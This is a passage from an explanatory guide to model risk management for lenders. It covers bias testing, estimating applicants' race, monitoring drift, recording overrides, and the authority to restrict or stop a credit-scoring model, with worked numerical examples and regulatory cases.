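A lender can face legal action for not testing its models for bias. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office about its underwriting (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. One model used the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. The office alleged that this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised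 in approvals and loan terms.

The default rate at an applicant's college does bear on risk, so a reviewer looking at a single application might have thought it reasonable to consider. But using it means judging applicants by other people's records, and if ethnic groups attend different colleges, it can make the score depend indirectly on ethnicity. Comparing approvals by group, with and without the variable, would have revealed this effect.

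To settle the allegations, Earnest agreed to drop the variable and a rule that automatically declined some applicants because of their immigration status. It must also keep written policies on AI and report regularly to the attorney general's office. Orrick's *Massachusetts attorney general settles with student lender for $2.5M* (2025) reports that the attorney general relied on the state's Consumer Protection Act. The new federal rule would therefore probably not prevent a similar case.

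### The steps of a test

Software can do most of the calculation, but at each step a person has to settle something that the data cannot.

| Step | What software can do | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Identify groups | Match records or estimate membership | Whether the law permits it and the estimates are good enough |
| Compare rates | Calculate every measure, with its margin of error | Which measure to use, and why |
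| Control for other factors | Repeat the comparison among similar applicants | Which factors are legitimate |
| Find the variables responsible | Retrain the model without each variable | Whether a variable has a sound link to repayment |
| Search for alternatives | Train many models and rank them | What else to try, and how much accuracy to give up |
| Decide | Set out the options | Which model to use, and who answers for it |
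| Record | Save versions and results | The reasons for the decision |

The lender should run the comparison on both the model's outputs and the final decisions, since reviewers' reversals can widen or narrow a gap. It should also test combinations of characteristics. Meding notes that discrimination may affect only people with a particular combination, such as of sex and age, so a model could treat women and older people fairly on average and still disadvantage older women. If the lender tests twenty combinations, at least one will probably show a gap of 2 standard errors by chance, so the lender should check whether that gap recurs in the next month's data.

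### Finding out who belongs to which group

American lenders generally may not collect applicants' race or ethnicity, except for mortgages, where they must, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, explain. Many testers estimate it instead. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames and districts. For surname *s* and district *g*, the probability that a person belongs to group *r* is

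P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′),

where the sum covers all groups. Suppose 40 per cent of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B. Her district is home to 3 in every 1,000 members of group B and 1 in every 1,000 members of group A. The probability that she belongs to group B is

(0.4 × 0.003) / (0.4 × 0.003 + 0.6 × 0.001) = 0.67.

*STRATA* (2025), a paper on a rival method, puts BISG's usual accuracy in the low to mid 80s per cent and notes that BISG relies on static census data.

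BISG's formula assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated within a racial group, but relatives with the same surname often live near one another. The census also undercounts minority groups, and its surname files omit many of their rarer names. As a result, BISG's errors tend to depend on race, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

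Mistakes in estimating people's groups hide part of the gap in approval rates even when the mistakes are evenly spread. Suppose the lender's estimates assign 600 members of each group, A and B, to the other, so that 88 per cent of the labels are right. If the mislabelled people are approved at the same rate as the rest of their true group, the measured approval rates become 62.9 per cent for group A and 53.3 per cent for group B. The adverse impact ratio rises from 0.79 to 0.85, although the model has not changed.

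Xin and colleagues prove that mislabelling mixes the groups' results in this way. In practice, mislabelling can also exaggerate a gap, because the errors vary with a district's wealth and ethnic make-up. Studies have found both underestimates and overestimates. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) describes a study of small-business loans in which BISG gave an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points, while estimates based on photographs gave 2.3.

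How the lender uses the probabilities matters as well. A common method splits each applicant between the groups, so the woman above would count as two-thirds of a person in group B and one-third in group A. Each group's approval rate then includes people who belong to the other group. Fisher and colleagues instead fit a line that relates approval to the probability of belonging to each group. If the lender approves 61.3 per cent of applicants with a 20 per cent chance of being in group B, and 53.3 per cent of those with an 80 per cent chance, the line gives the true approval rates, which are 64 per cent for group A and 50.7 per cent for group B.

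In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgage data, combining this approach with probabilities better matched to applicants' incomes cut the typical error in the Black–white adverse impact ratio from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points. All three researchers work for Stratyfy, a financial technology company. The line is reliable only if names and addresses have no effect on approval beyond what group membership explains. In a simulation by Pace that they discuss, a similar estimate was materially wrong when a fee depended on the income of the applicant's neighbourhood, and a biased lending model's decisions could easily depend on it too.

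Using surnames alone avoids the difficulty with addresses but gives a less precise answer. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) offers another correction. It allows addresses to affect the outcome but assumes that surnames do not affect it among people with the same race, address and other known characteristics.

The GDPR tightly restricts European lenders' use of data on ethnicity, religion and health, but does not class sex or age as sensitive data. The restriction probably also applies to ethnicity estimated from a surname. The AI Act has an exception for using such data to look for bias, which originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Union replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

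The permission is narrow. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, a limit that European data protection bodies had urged in January, according to the National Law Review. An organisation must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and security measures include replacing names with codes.
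- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations and with records of who used the data.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The fourth condition could make it hard to hire an outside tester, and the fifth makes it harder to keep data for later tests. Article 4a does not require deployers to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems, including lenders that build their own scoring models, have a separate duty to examine their data for bias.

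### Explaining the gap

Once the lender has found a gap, it needs to know whether the groups differ in ways that are relevant to repayment. For example, it could divide its applicants by their existing debts.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Low debts | 3,800 of 5,000 (76%) | 1,050 of 1,500 (70%) |
| High debts | 680 of 2,000 (34%) | 470 of 1,500 (31.3%) |
| All | 4,480 of 7,000 (64%) | 1,520 of 3,000 (50.7%) |

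Half of group B has high debts, compared with two-sevenths of group A. If the model approved group B at group A's rate within each debt band, it would approve 1,650 members of group B, or 55 per cent. Debt therefore accounts for 9 points of the 13.3-point gap. It does not explain the other 4.3 points, or 130 applications a month.

A lender can easily control for too much. If it compared only people with the same model score, the gap would vanish, because the score determines the decision. Comparing people within the same postal district could also shrink the gap, but if the district stands in for ethnicity, this would hide the bias that the district introduces. Before adding a control, the lender should be able to explain why the factor affects repayment and why it isn't just a proxy for group membership. This is easier to explain for debt than for address. Even if the control is sound, the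 9 points still count as a disadvantage that the lender may have to justify.

To find the source of the remaining gap, the lender can remove one variable at a time, retrain the model, and see how the approval rates and accuracy change. Suppose most of the 4.3 points come from "months in current job", one of the two facts that raised the applicant's score in the earlier example. Members of group B move between seasonal employers more often, so they have spent less time in their current jobs even when they are rarely out of work. Removing one variable can understate its effect if another carries the same information, so the lender should also test removing related variables together.

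A person who knows the labour market can then ask what the variable was for. If it was meant to measure steady income, "months employed in the past three years" might do that with less harm to seasonal workers. Software could test this alternative against past loans, but somebody would first have to think of it and obtain the data.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can sometimes reduce a gap without changing any variables. Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order in which the program reads the data, so retraining the same kind of model can produce one that is about as accurate as the first but has a different effect on each group. Hays and colleagues describe a search in which a firm trains many models, keeps those that meet its business needs and picks the one with the smallest gap.

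Critics object that such a search could go on forever, because the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule. If training one more model costs *c*, and the firm values a one-point reduction in the gap at *b*, it can stop when

expected reduction from one more model ≤ c / b.

If a model costs €200 to train and the lender values a one-point reduction in the gap at €20,000, it can stop training models when another would narrow the gap by no more than 0.01 points on average. The lender cannot know that average in advance, so the method calculates an upper limit that is very likely to hold, which the lender could show to a court. On public credit and housing data, the gain from each further model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten.

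This rule covers only repeated training by a fixed procedure. It cannot show that no better variable exists. The smallest gap among 60 models may also be partly due to chance in the test data, so the lender should check the selected model on applications not used in the search.

Nobody has settled how much accuracy a lender must give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that few institutions apply rigid rules. Some accept an alternative that performs within one or two percentage points of the current model, or within its margin of error. Others accept one less accurate than the current model but better than an earlier version.

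Suppose the lender measures performance by taking pairs of past borrowers, one who defaulted and one who repaid, and counting how often the model gives the defaulter the higher risk. Its search produces these options:

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Group A approved | Group B approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 78.0% | 64.0% | 50.7% | 0.79 |
| Best of 60 retrained models | 77.9% | 63.8% | 52.3% | 0.82 |
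| New employment variable | 77.5% | 63.5% | 55.0% | 0.87 |
| No information on debts | 73.2% | 62.0% | 58.0% | 0.94 |

The second model would be enough for a lender that cared only about passing the four-fifths rule. The third is half a point less accurate than the current model and approves 130 more members of group B and 35 fewer members of group A each month. The fourth has the best ratio, but it is nearly five points less accurate and would approve people whose debts already leave them unable to repay. The third is the easiest to defend, provided it does not create a new gap for another group, such as older applicants.

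The accountable executive should make that choice on the validator's advice, because the choice trades one group's approvals against another's and against the lender's losses. The record should state the measure, the date the lender chose it, the source of the group data and its likely errors, the controls, and every model the lender considered. It should also give the reason for rejecting each alternative, because a court or supervisor may later ask why the lender did not use a less discriminatory one.

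## Finding and investigating unexpected results

A model that passes its tests before launch can still go wrong afterwards, and a lender will notice only if it has a baseline to compare new results with. Upstart, an American company, uses AI to approve and price loans. In the third quarter of 2025, the share of applications that ended in a loan fell from 23.9 to 20.6 per cent, a difference of nearly 70,000 loans. In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the chief executive first said the model had responded to economic signals and was "behaving exactly as it was designed", but later, answering a question, said it was "maybe overreacting". Investors have since sued, alleging that executives misled them about the model, according to Banking Dive.

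Both descriptions could be true, since a company can design a model that overreacts. To judge whether this one had overreacted, Upstart would have needed to write down, before the quarter began, how much approvals should fall when its index of economic conditions rises by a given amount. Expectations written afterwards tend to fit whatever happened.

### Setting ranges before launch

The lender in the example can set its first ranges by running a new model alongside the old one for a few months without acting on the new scores.

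| Measure | Expected each month | Investigate if outside | Known after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% | 58–62% | A day |
| Scores in the low, middle and high risk bands | 50%, 30%, 20% | 2 points either way in any band | A day |
| Wrong decisions in the random sample of 300 files | 10 | 4–16 | A month |
| Overrides, where a reviewer departs from the model, as a share of reviewed files | 11% | 8–14% | A month |
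| Complaints about lending decisions | 40 | 27–53 | A month |
| Defaults among 6,000 new loans | 300 | 265–335 | A year |

The lower limits matter as much as the upper ones, because a fall in overrides to 3 per cent could mean that the model has improved or that the reviewers have stopped reading the files.

Narrow ranges cause false alarms. If each of the six measures independently fell outside its range by chance one month in twenty, at least one would do so about one month in four. Staff who investigate that often and find nothing will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

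The OCC framework lets banks set thresholds based on how much they expect results to vary and how much harm a failure could do, according to Morrison Foerster. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. If the lender pays a loan to the wrong person, it should investigate even when every monthly average is normal.

### Measuring drift

Lenders often summarise a change in scores with the population stability index, which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, call "something of an industry standard". It adds up the following quantity for every score band:

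(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if no band has changed and grows as the shares move away from what the lender expected.

Suppose the lender's low, middle and high risk bands hold 40, 30 and 30 per cent of applicants instead of the expected 50, 30 and 20. The index is

(0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5) + 0 + (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063.

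Lenders usually treat a value above 0.10 as a warning and one above 0.25 as a major shift, so 0.063 would cause no concern. Yet the riskiest band has grown from 2,000 applicants a month to 3,000. If the model approves everyone in the low band, a third of the middle band and nobody in the high band, the approval rate has fallen from 60 to 50 per cent.

Du Pisanie and colleagues note that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically, but significance tests also work poorly on the large samples lenders have, where even a trivial change can count as significant. With 10,000 applications, chance alone would produce an index of about 0.0002, so 0.063 is a real change. At a branch with only 40 applications a month, chance would push the index above 0.10 roughly one month in seven. A single threshold can therefore be too lax for the whole lender and too strict for a branch. A better approach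 is to set a limit directly on the riskiest band, based on how large a change there would matter to the business and its customers.

The lender should also calculate the index for each input. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that one input may push scores up while another pushes them down, leaving the average risk unchanged.

A high index doesn't show what caused a shift. In one example, a new credit provider checks everybody's credit record for marketing purposes, which adds an enquiry to each record. A model that treats several recent enquiries as a sign of risk will then score people as riskier, although they are as likely to repay as before.

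### Comparing scores with what happened

The stability index can show that applicants have changed, but checking whether the scores are still right requires outcomes analysis. If the lender's 6,000 new loans have an average predicted risk of 5 per cent, about 300 should default within a year. If 390 do, the model has probably underestimated the risk, although a recession could also cause many borrowers to default together.

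The lender has to wait a year for that figure, and by then it will have made about 70,000 more loans. Within weeks, it can check for missed first payments, which can expose fraud and gross errors but reveal less about borrowers who get into difficulty later.

Waiting does not show a lender whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports that in 2012 LendingClub rejected 337,277 applications and issued 53,367 of the loans in the data, of which 8,644 ended in default. The repayment records are compatible with a default rate among all applicants of 2 per cent, if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, or 89 per cent, if all of them would have.

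Over half of the applications had either no standard credit score or one below LendingClub's minimum of 660. None of these led to a loan, so the data contain no repayment records for borrowers with similar credit scores.

One common response, described in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), is to ignore rejected applicants and test the model only on approved ones. Another is reject inference, which uses the records of approved borrowers to estimate how declined applicants would have repaid, for example by giving more weight to borrowers who resemble the declined applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version that outperformed earlier ones on real credit data. But according to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik found that the assumption behind reject inference holds only under narrow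 conditions.

Good reviewers can make reject inference less reliable. In the earlier example, the risk of default after a fall in income was 8 per cent if the fall was temporary and 20 per cent if it was lasting. If reviewers approve only applicants who prove that the fall was temporary, the lender will record a default rate of 8 per cent among borrowers whose income fell. Applying that rate to the applicants it declined would badly understate their risk, because they would include most of the applicants whose fall in income was lasting.

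*How Costly is Noise?* uses declined applicants' repayments on other credit products instead. These are real outcomes, but the other loans may have been smaller or cheaper, and people whom every lender refused have no such record.

The lender gets the most direct evidence by approving a random sample of applicants near the cut-off, as suggested earlier. Suppose it approves 50 applicants a month who score between 10 and 12 per cent. After a year it has made 600 loans, and the model predicts about 66 defaults. If 100 default, the model is underestimating risk near the cut-off. If only 30 do, the lender has been turning away good borrowers. The lender can't use this test to judge applicants who score 40 per cent, and lending to them as an experiment could leave many with debts they cannot repay.

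### What front-line staff can see

Front-line staff can sometimes catch an error that nobody has yet found in the data. The child welfare screeners in Allegheny County saw scores from 1 to 20, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a fault in the tool that produced them. When the tool looked up a family's history, the county's database sometimes wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long record could look like one with none. When the researchers recalculated the scores, most were the same as those the screeners had seen, or close to them.

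The screeners' tendency to depart from wrong scores was clearest when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent for investigation almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. These decisions seem to have been sound, because social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations in which the score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

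The tool also flagged the highest-risk reports, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one. Screeners sent 66 per cent of all flagged reports for investigation, but only 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners could do this. They had information from the original call and could open the county's records, which still showed the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool did not explain its scores. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have led screeners to think they did not need to open the records.

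In a 2022 follow-up with the same main title, Fogliato and colleagues accounted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation, and again found that screeners compensated for scores that were too low. But screeners seemed more likely to investigate a report if it carried a mistaken flag than if it carried none, and social workers seemed less likely to find that these families needed help. There were just 41 such reports, so this is only weak evidence of automation bias. The fault also did not affect families at random, so screeners may have been responding to other differences between them.

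The screeners seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the tool was faulty. Staff can easily explain away a strange score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found this in another county, Douglas County, Colorado, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* They studied transcripts of meetings about 207 reports, where some teams saw a risk score after discussing each report.

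The caseworkers never questioned a score that matched their own judgment. When a score differed, they usually blamed the tool's limitations, and high scores changed only two decisions. In one meeting, they said a surprisingly low score was probably due to the family having no history. The false zeros in Allegheny County would also have looked like a lack of history. The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, but it is a good reason to check staff's explanations against the data.

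A lender can spot recurring problems by collecting reviewers' written reasons for their decisions in one place. One note saying that an applicant's employment record was wrong may reflect a typing error, but ten such notes in a week suggest a fault in the data.

### Investigating a surprise

Suppose the lender's approval rate has fallen from 60 to 50 per cent, as in the example above, and nobody knows why. A validator first confirms the figure by recounting the applications, checking that the month's data are complete, and replaying a few declined applications to see whether the stored model returns the same scores. The fall is about 20 times its standard error, so she can rule out chance.

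She then lists every change to the lender's code, forms and data suppliers, and plots the results by day. A software fault tends to start on a particular day, while a change in who applies often builds up over weeks.

According to the CFPB (2025), the credit bureau Equifax introduced a fault on 17 March 2022 when it changed the code on a scoring server. Some inputs to its scores depend on the date, such as whether someone has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. The new code calculated these from a fixed date instead of the current one. Equifax sold incorrect scores until 8 April. It later found that more than 600,000 people's scores had been at least 10 points too low.

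The CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* attributes the error to "test code" in a live system. Equifax had to pay a $15 million penalty, which also covered failures in how it handled consumers' disputes. In a separate settlement with New York over the error, it agreed to update its policies for controlling such changes, according to Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA for inaccurate credit score* (2025). Lenders that bought the scores could not inspect the code, but a daily chart of each purchased input might have shown a sudden change on 17 March.

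If the validator finds no such change in her own records, she compares results across branches, products, protected groups and application routes to find where they have shifted. Here the whole shift comes from applications that came through a price comparison website.

| | Low risk | Middle | High risk | Approved | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison website | 500 | 900 | 1,600 | 800 of 3,000 (27%) | 0.69 |
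| All other applications | 3,500 | 2,100 | 1,400 | 4,200 of 7,000 (60%) | 0 |
| Total | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 0.063 |

The index for the website is far above the higher customary threshold, although the index for the whole lender looked harmless. The website receives about 150 applications a day, and the model was approving about 40 of them instead of the usual 90. Someone watching daily website approvals could have raised the alarm on the first day.

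The website may have begun to attract riskier borrowers. To test this, the validator scores the same applications with an older, simpler model that uses only income, debts and repayment history. This model rates the website's applicants as no riskier than before, which suggests that the fault lies in an input it does not use.

The validator asks the reviewers what they have noticed. Two recall phoning applicants from the website who had been with the same employer for years, although their files showed zero months in their current job. She compares the files with the website's form and finds that the employment question was optional and that the lender's software recorded every blank answer as zero.

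The lender now has to decide whether to monitor the model, restrict its use, adjust it or stop using it. Monitoring alone would have been reasonable if the website's new applicants really had been riskier, because the additional declines would have been justified.

Since the scores are wrong, the lender should immediately stop using the model for applications from the website. The lender's reviewers can handle only 1,800 files a month, so they cannot review all 3,000. The older model can score these applications while the reviewers check the ones it would decline.

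The lasting fix is to make the software treat a blank as missing and ask the applicant for the answer. Adjusting the model before finding the cause would have been a mistake. For example, the lender could have restored its usual approval rate by raising the cut-off for everyone who applied through the website, but it would then have approved some people who were likely to default. If borrowers' repayment habits had changed, the lender might have had to recalibrate the scores or rebuild the model, two of the remedies in the Federal Reserve guidance.

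Stopping the model altogether is the safest choice when the lender cannot tell which scores are wrong, but it requires someone with the authority and the means to do it. A Wolters Kluwer study found most banks unprepared to stop a malfunctioning AI model or report its failure, according to *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026).

Correcting the software will not help the people the model has already declined. At the usual approval rate, 1,800 of the website's applicants would have received loans that month instead of 800. The lender should obtain the missing answers, score all 3,000 applications again and contact everyone it should have approved. By then, some may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

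## Challenging a model, overriding it and enforcing the decision

The two reviewers who phoned applicants from the comparison website could each help one person by overriding the model's output, but the model would have kept declining others who had left the employment question blank. To help them, somebody had to challenge the model itself by showing that its data, method or use was wrong and getting it changed.

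Overriding a model requires authority over one loan, while challenging it requires influence over software that other people built and the business depends on. An override can be right even when the model is sound, because no model has every fact. For example, an applicant who took unpaid leave may be a better risk than her score suggests if the model doesn't account for the leave. But if staff give the same reason for 40 overrides in a month, the lender has grounds to challenge the model.

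### What effective challenge requires

Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, effective challenge requires expertise, independence and standing. The illustrative lender could have any two of these without the third.

| Condition | When it is present | When it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The validator retrains the model without "months in current job" and measures the effect on group B | She confirms that the paperwork is complete but can't judge whether the variable makes sense |
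| Independence | Her pay and promotion do not depend on the model's launch | She reports to a manager whose bonus depends on loan volume, and she softens her findings |
| Standing | The lender restricts the model when she reports the fault | The developers thank her and put the fault at the bottom of their list |

A lack of standing is the easiest of these to overlook, because the lender will still have a competent and honest validation report on file. The attachment to the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) suggests a practical test. Validators can demonstrate influence by pointing to a pattern of cases in which the bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of their work.

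Business users also challenge models, but selectively. The Federal Reserve's 2011 text warns that they focus on what affects their own results or pay, and are less likely to question an outcome that benefits them. A sales manager at the lender will complain about good customers the model declined, but has little reason to complain about doubtful ones it approved, at least until they default.

### Does independence need a separate department?

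Under the 2011 guidance, the people validating a model should generally have had no responsibility for developing or using it and no stake in the result. The 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, drops that general rule, and validation is judged by its rigour and effectiveness, regardless of organisational structure.

The change is smaller than it sounds, because SR 11-7 already treated independence as a way to get incentives right and said it should be "judged by actions and outcomes". It let developers and users do some validation themselves, provided an independent party critically reviewed their work and did further checks. SR 26-2 still asks for objectivity and warns about conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models.

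The new approach has practical advantages. A lender with three modelling specialists cannot easily put one in a separate department, and the colleague who knows most about a method may be the best person to find its flaws. Even a separate department can approve models without testing them properly.

However, rigour is much harder to check than a reporting line. An auditor can find out in minutes who sets a validator's bonus, but needs much of the validator's expertise to judge whether a review was rigorous, and may have only the validator's own report to go on. A bank that wanted to save money could merge the two teams and claim that its reviews were as thorough as before.

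Separation seems worthwhile where a model can do serious harm. The OCC's November framework for examiners similarly suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, described separate OCC guidelines that called for banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a written framework covering three lines of defence. The OCC was proposing to revise those guidelines at the time.

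Practitioners disagree about SR 26-2. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's briefing, reports relief that banks can concentrate on the models that matter most and concern that the guidance omits generative and agentic AI. CRA would judge validators partly by whether they can force timely repairs, and expects internal auditors to spend more time checking this and less time retesting models. A commentator in American Banker expects examiners to keep asking banks how they challenge the systems that the guidance leaves out.

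### Recording an override

A lender can learn from overrides only if it records them in a form it can count. The record for the applicant with the 14 per cent score might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 14% risk, decline, with the model version | Shows what the reviewer departed from |
| Decision | Approve | Gives the direction of the override |
| Coded reason | New fact: fall in income was temporary | Lets the lender count similar cases |
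| Evidence | April payslip, employer's letter | Lets another person check the reason |
| Reviewer | Names of the first and second readers | Reveals differences between reviewers |
| Time | When she opened the file, saw the score and decided | Exposes hurried decisions and late-day effects |
| Later outcome | Blank until the borrower defaults or a year passes | Shows whether the override was right |

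The lender should be able to see from the reason code who has to act. "Input was wrong" goes to whoever manages the data, and "new fact" goes to the developers, who may be able to add a question to the application form. "Same facts, weighed differently" goes to the second reader. If reviewers often choose "other", the list needs new codes.

When a reviewer rejects an applicant the model approved, the lender never makes the loan, so it has no outcome to record. The lender could let the model's approval stand in a few randomly chosen cases, limited to small loans and excluding suspected fraud.

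### What 204 overrides can show

Under the earlier assumptions, with one reader deciding each file, the lender's reviewers reverse 204 of the 1,800 outputs they check in a month. Suppose 120 of these overrides approve applicants the model declined, and 84 refuse applicants it approved.

Of the 120 approvals, 95 went to group A, or 3.8 per cent of its 2,520 declined applicants, and 25 went to group B, or 1.7 per cent of its 1,480. At group A's rate, another 31 people in group B would have received loans. The difference between the two rates is 3.7 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. These overrides widen the gap in approval rates from 13.3 to 13.9 percentage points, not counting the 84 refusals.

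The figures do not yet show that the reviewers were unfair, because the reviewers did not read every declined file. If they read 860, the meaning of the 95 and 25 approvals would depend on whose files those 860 were.

| Declined files read | Group A overridden | Group B overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 680 from group A, 180 from group B | 95 of 680 (14.0%) | 25 of 180 (13.9%) |
| 540 from group A, 320 from group B | 95 of 540 (17.6%) | 25 of 320 (7.8%) |

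In the first case, the reviewers treated all the files they saw the same way, and the rules that choose files for review caused the difference. The lender should change those rules. In the second case, the reviewers overrode the model more than twice as often for group A, and the lender has to find out why.

The model may have made more mistakes about group A, though that would be surprising here because "months in current job" counted unfairly against group B's seasonal workers. Reviewers may also find it harder to confirm a seasonal worker's income or make less effort to do so, and some may be prejudiced.

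The lender can test each of these explanations. It can use the evidence field to compare how often reviewers phoned applicants from each group or asked them for documents. It can give a sample of declined files to new reviewers, with names and addresses hidden, and see whether the gap shrinks. If it assigns files to reviewers at random, it can tell whether one or two people account for most of the gap.

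Repayments offer another test, but a slow one. If reviewers demand stronger evidence from group B, the people they approve from that group should default less often. A year of overrides would produce about 1,140 loans to group A and 300 to group B. If about 8 per cent defaulted, a difference of less than 3.5 percentage points between the groups' default rates could easily be due to chance. Even a larger difference would not be conclusive, because two groups can face the same standard and still have different average risks.

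SR 11-7 called for banks to analyse overrides, in a passage that SR 26-2 does not repeat. According to that passage, the model often needs revision when the override rate is high or when overrides consistently improve results. If the lender's 1,440 override approvals in a year had an average predicted risk of 12 per cent and only 8 per cent defaulted, the reviewers would be spotting something that the model misses and that the developers should try to include.

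In the example, the model gets 235 of the 1,800 files wrong. If reviewers overrode 450 files, or 25 per cent, at least 215 of those overrides would be mistakes unless the model had become worse. If they overrode only 54, or 3 per cent, they would leave at least 181 errors in place unless the model had improved. A low override rate can mean that reviewers defer to the model, for the reasons described earlier, or that the software makes overriding it tedious.

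A change in procedure can also change the override rate. If the lender required two readers to agree on every reversal, the expected number of overrides would fall from 204 to about 87, or 5 per cent of reviewed files. That is below the lender's alarm threshold of 8 per cent, so the alarm would go off every month until someone set a new range.

### Who can restrict or stop a model

A challenge to a model needs a deadline and must reach someone who can act on it. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that American supervisors were asking firms about "kill switches" and who has authority to intervene. The Wolters Kluwer survey mentioned earlier suggests that many banks would struggle to answer. According to CIMCON, a software vendor, 72 per cent of the 230 bankers surveyed named kill switches or reporting AI failures to regulators as their least-prepared area, which does not mean that 72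 per cent of banks are unable to stop a model.

Neither version of the American guidance sets deadlines for resolving an objection. The lender might adopt these.

| Step | Who acts | What they can do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Any reviewer, business user or validator | Log the objection and hold the affected files | Same day |
| Restrict | Validator | Bar the model from a type of application | One working day |
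| Stop | Validator, model owner or accountable executive, acting alone | Switch to the older scorecard | At once, with reasons afterwards |
| Answer | Model owner | Fix the fault or rebut the objection in writing | Ten working days |
| Decide | Accountable executive | Accept the answer, or order a repair or withdrawal | Five more working days |
| Appeal | Validator | Send the objection to the board's risk committee | Next meeting, within 30 days |

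The lender restricts the model before arguing about the challenge because delay harms applicants. The fault in the website's form led the model to decline about 50 people a day whom it would normally have approved. If the lender had left the model running while the owner took ten working days to answer, the model would have wrongly declined about 500 people.

One person can stop the model, but restarting it should take two people, including the validator. Letting one person stop it makes false alarms more likely, but the lender can tolerate a few because it keeps an older scorecard in reserve.

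If the model owner misses the deadline, the restriction should stay in force automatically. Otherwise, the owner could defeat an objection by ignoring it. Exceptions need end dates for the same reason. SR 11-7 gave control staff the authority to restrict models and let them grant temporary exceptions to normal validation, subject to timelines and limits on use. SR 26-2 also allows the use of a model before validation is complete, for example to meet an urgent business need, with controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring.

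An objection can still fail to reach the board. Under SR 11-7, directors were to make sure that model risk stayed within their tolerance, but they relied on reports from senior management. A manager who disagrees with a validator might summarise her objection as "minor data issues under review". The validator should therefore be able to send her objection to the committee in her own words. The executive can attach a reply but should not be able to edit or withhold the objection. Internal auditors can compare the log with the committee's papers.

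SR 26-2 does not discuss the board's role. The OCC's framework does, but only as something banks may consider. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework suggests that internal reports may cover incidents, exceptions to controls and the results of assurance work.

### Challenging a vendor's model

Many lenders buy their models, and the vendor may refuse to show them the code. Under SR 26-2, sound practice still includes understanding a purchased model's design, development data and performance. CRA considers this more demanding than before and expects small banks to struggle with it because they have little leverage over a large vendor. It suggests they pool their efforts and share validation standards.

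A validator can learn a good deal about a model without seeing its code. SR 11-7 recommended relying more on sensitivity analysis in such cases, which means changing an input and observing the output. If the lender had bought its scoring model, the validator could submit 200 past applications three times, with "months in current job" set to 24, then set to zero, then left blank. If the blank and the zero always produced the same score, she would have good reason to suspect that the software treats missing answers as zeros.

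She can also compare the vendor's scores with scores from a simple model built by the lender, and examine the files where they differ most. SR 11-7 cautioned against taking too much comfort from close agreement. The most direct evidence comes from the lender's own borrowers, because a vendor's good results may come from very different borrowers.

The lender cannot repair the vendor's model, but it can negotiate the contract and stop using the model. The contract should allow test queries, require notice before the vendor changes the model, and set a deadline for the vendor to answer objections. The lender should also be able to stop using the scores without the vendor's help. SR 11-7 advised banks to plan for losing a vendor's model, and supervisors now ask about exit strategies, according to The Daily Record.

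### Reviews that existed on paper

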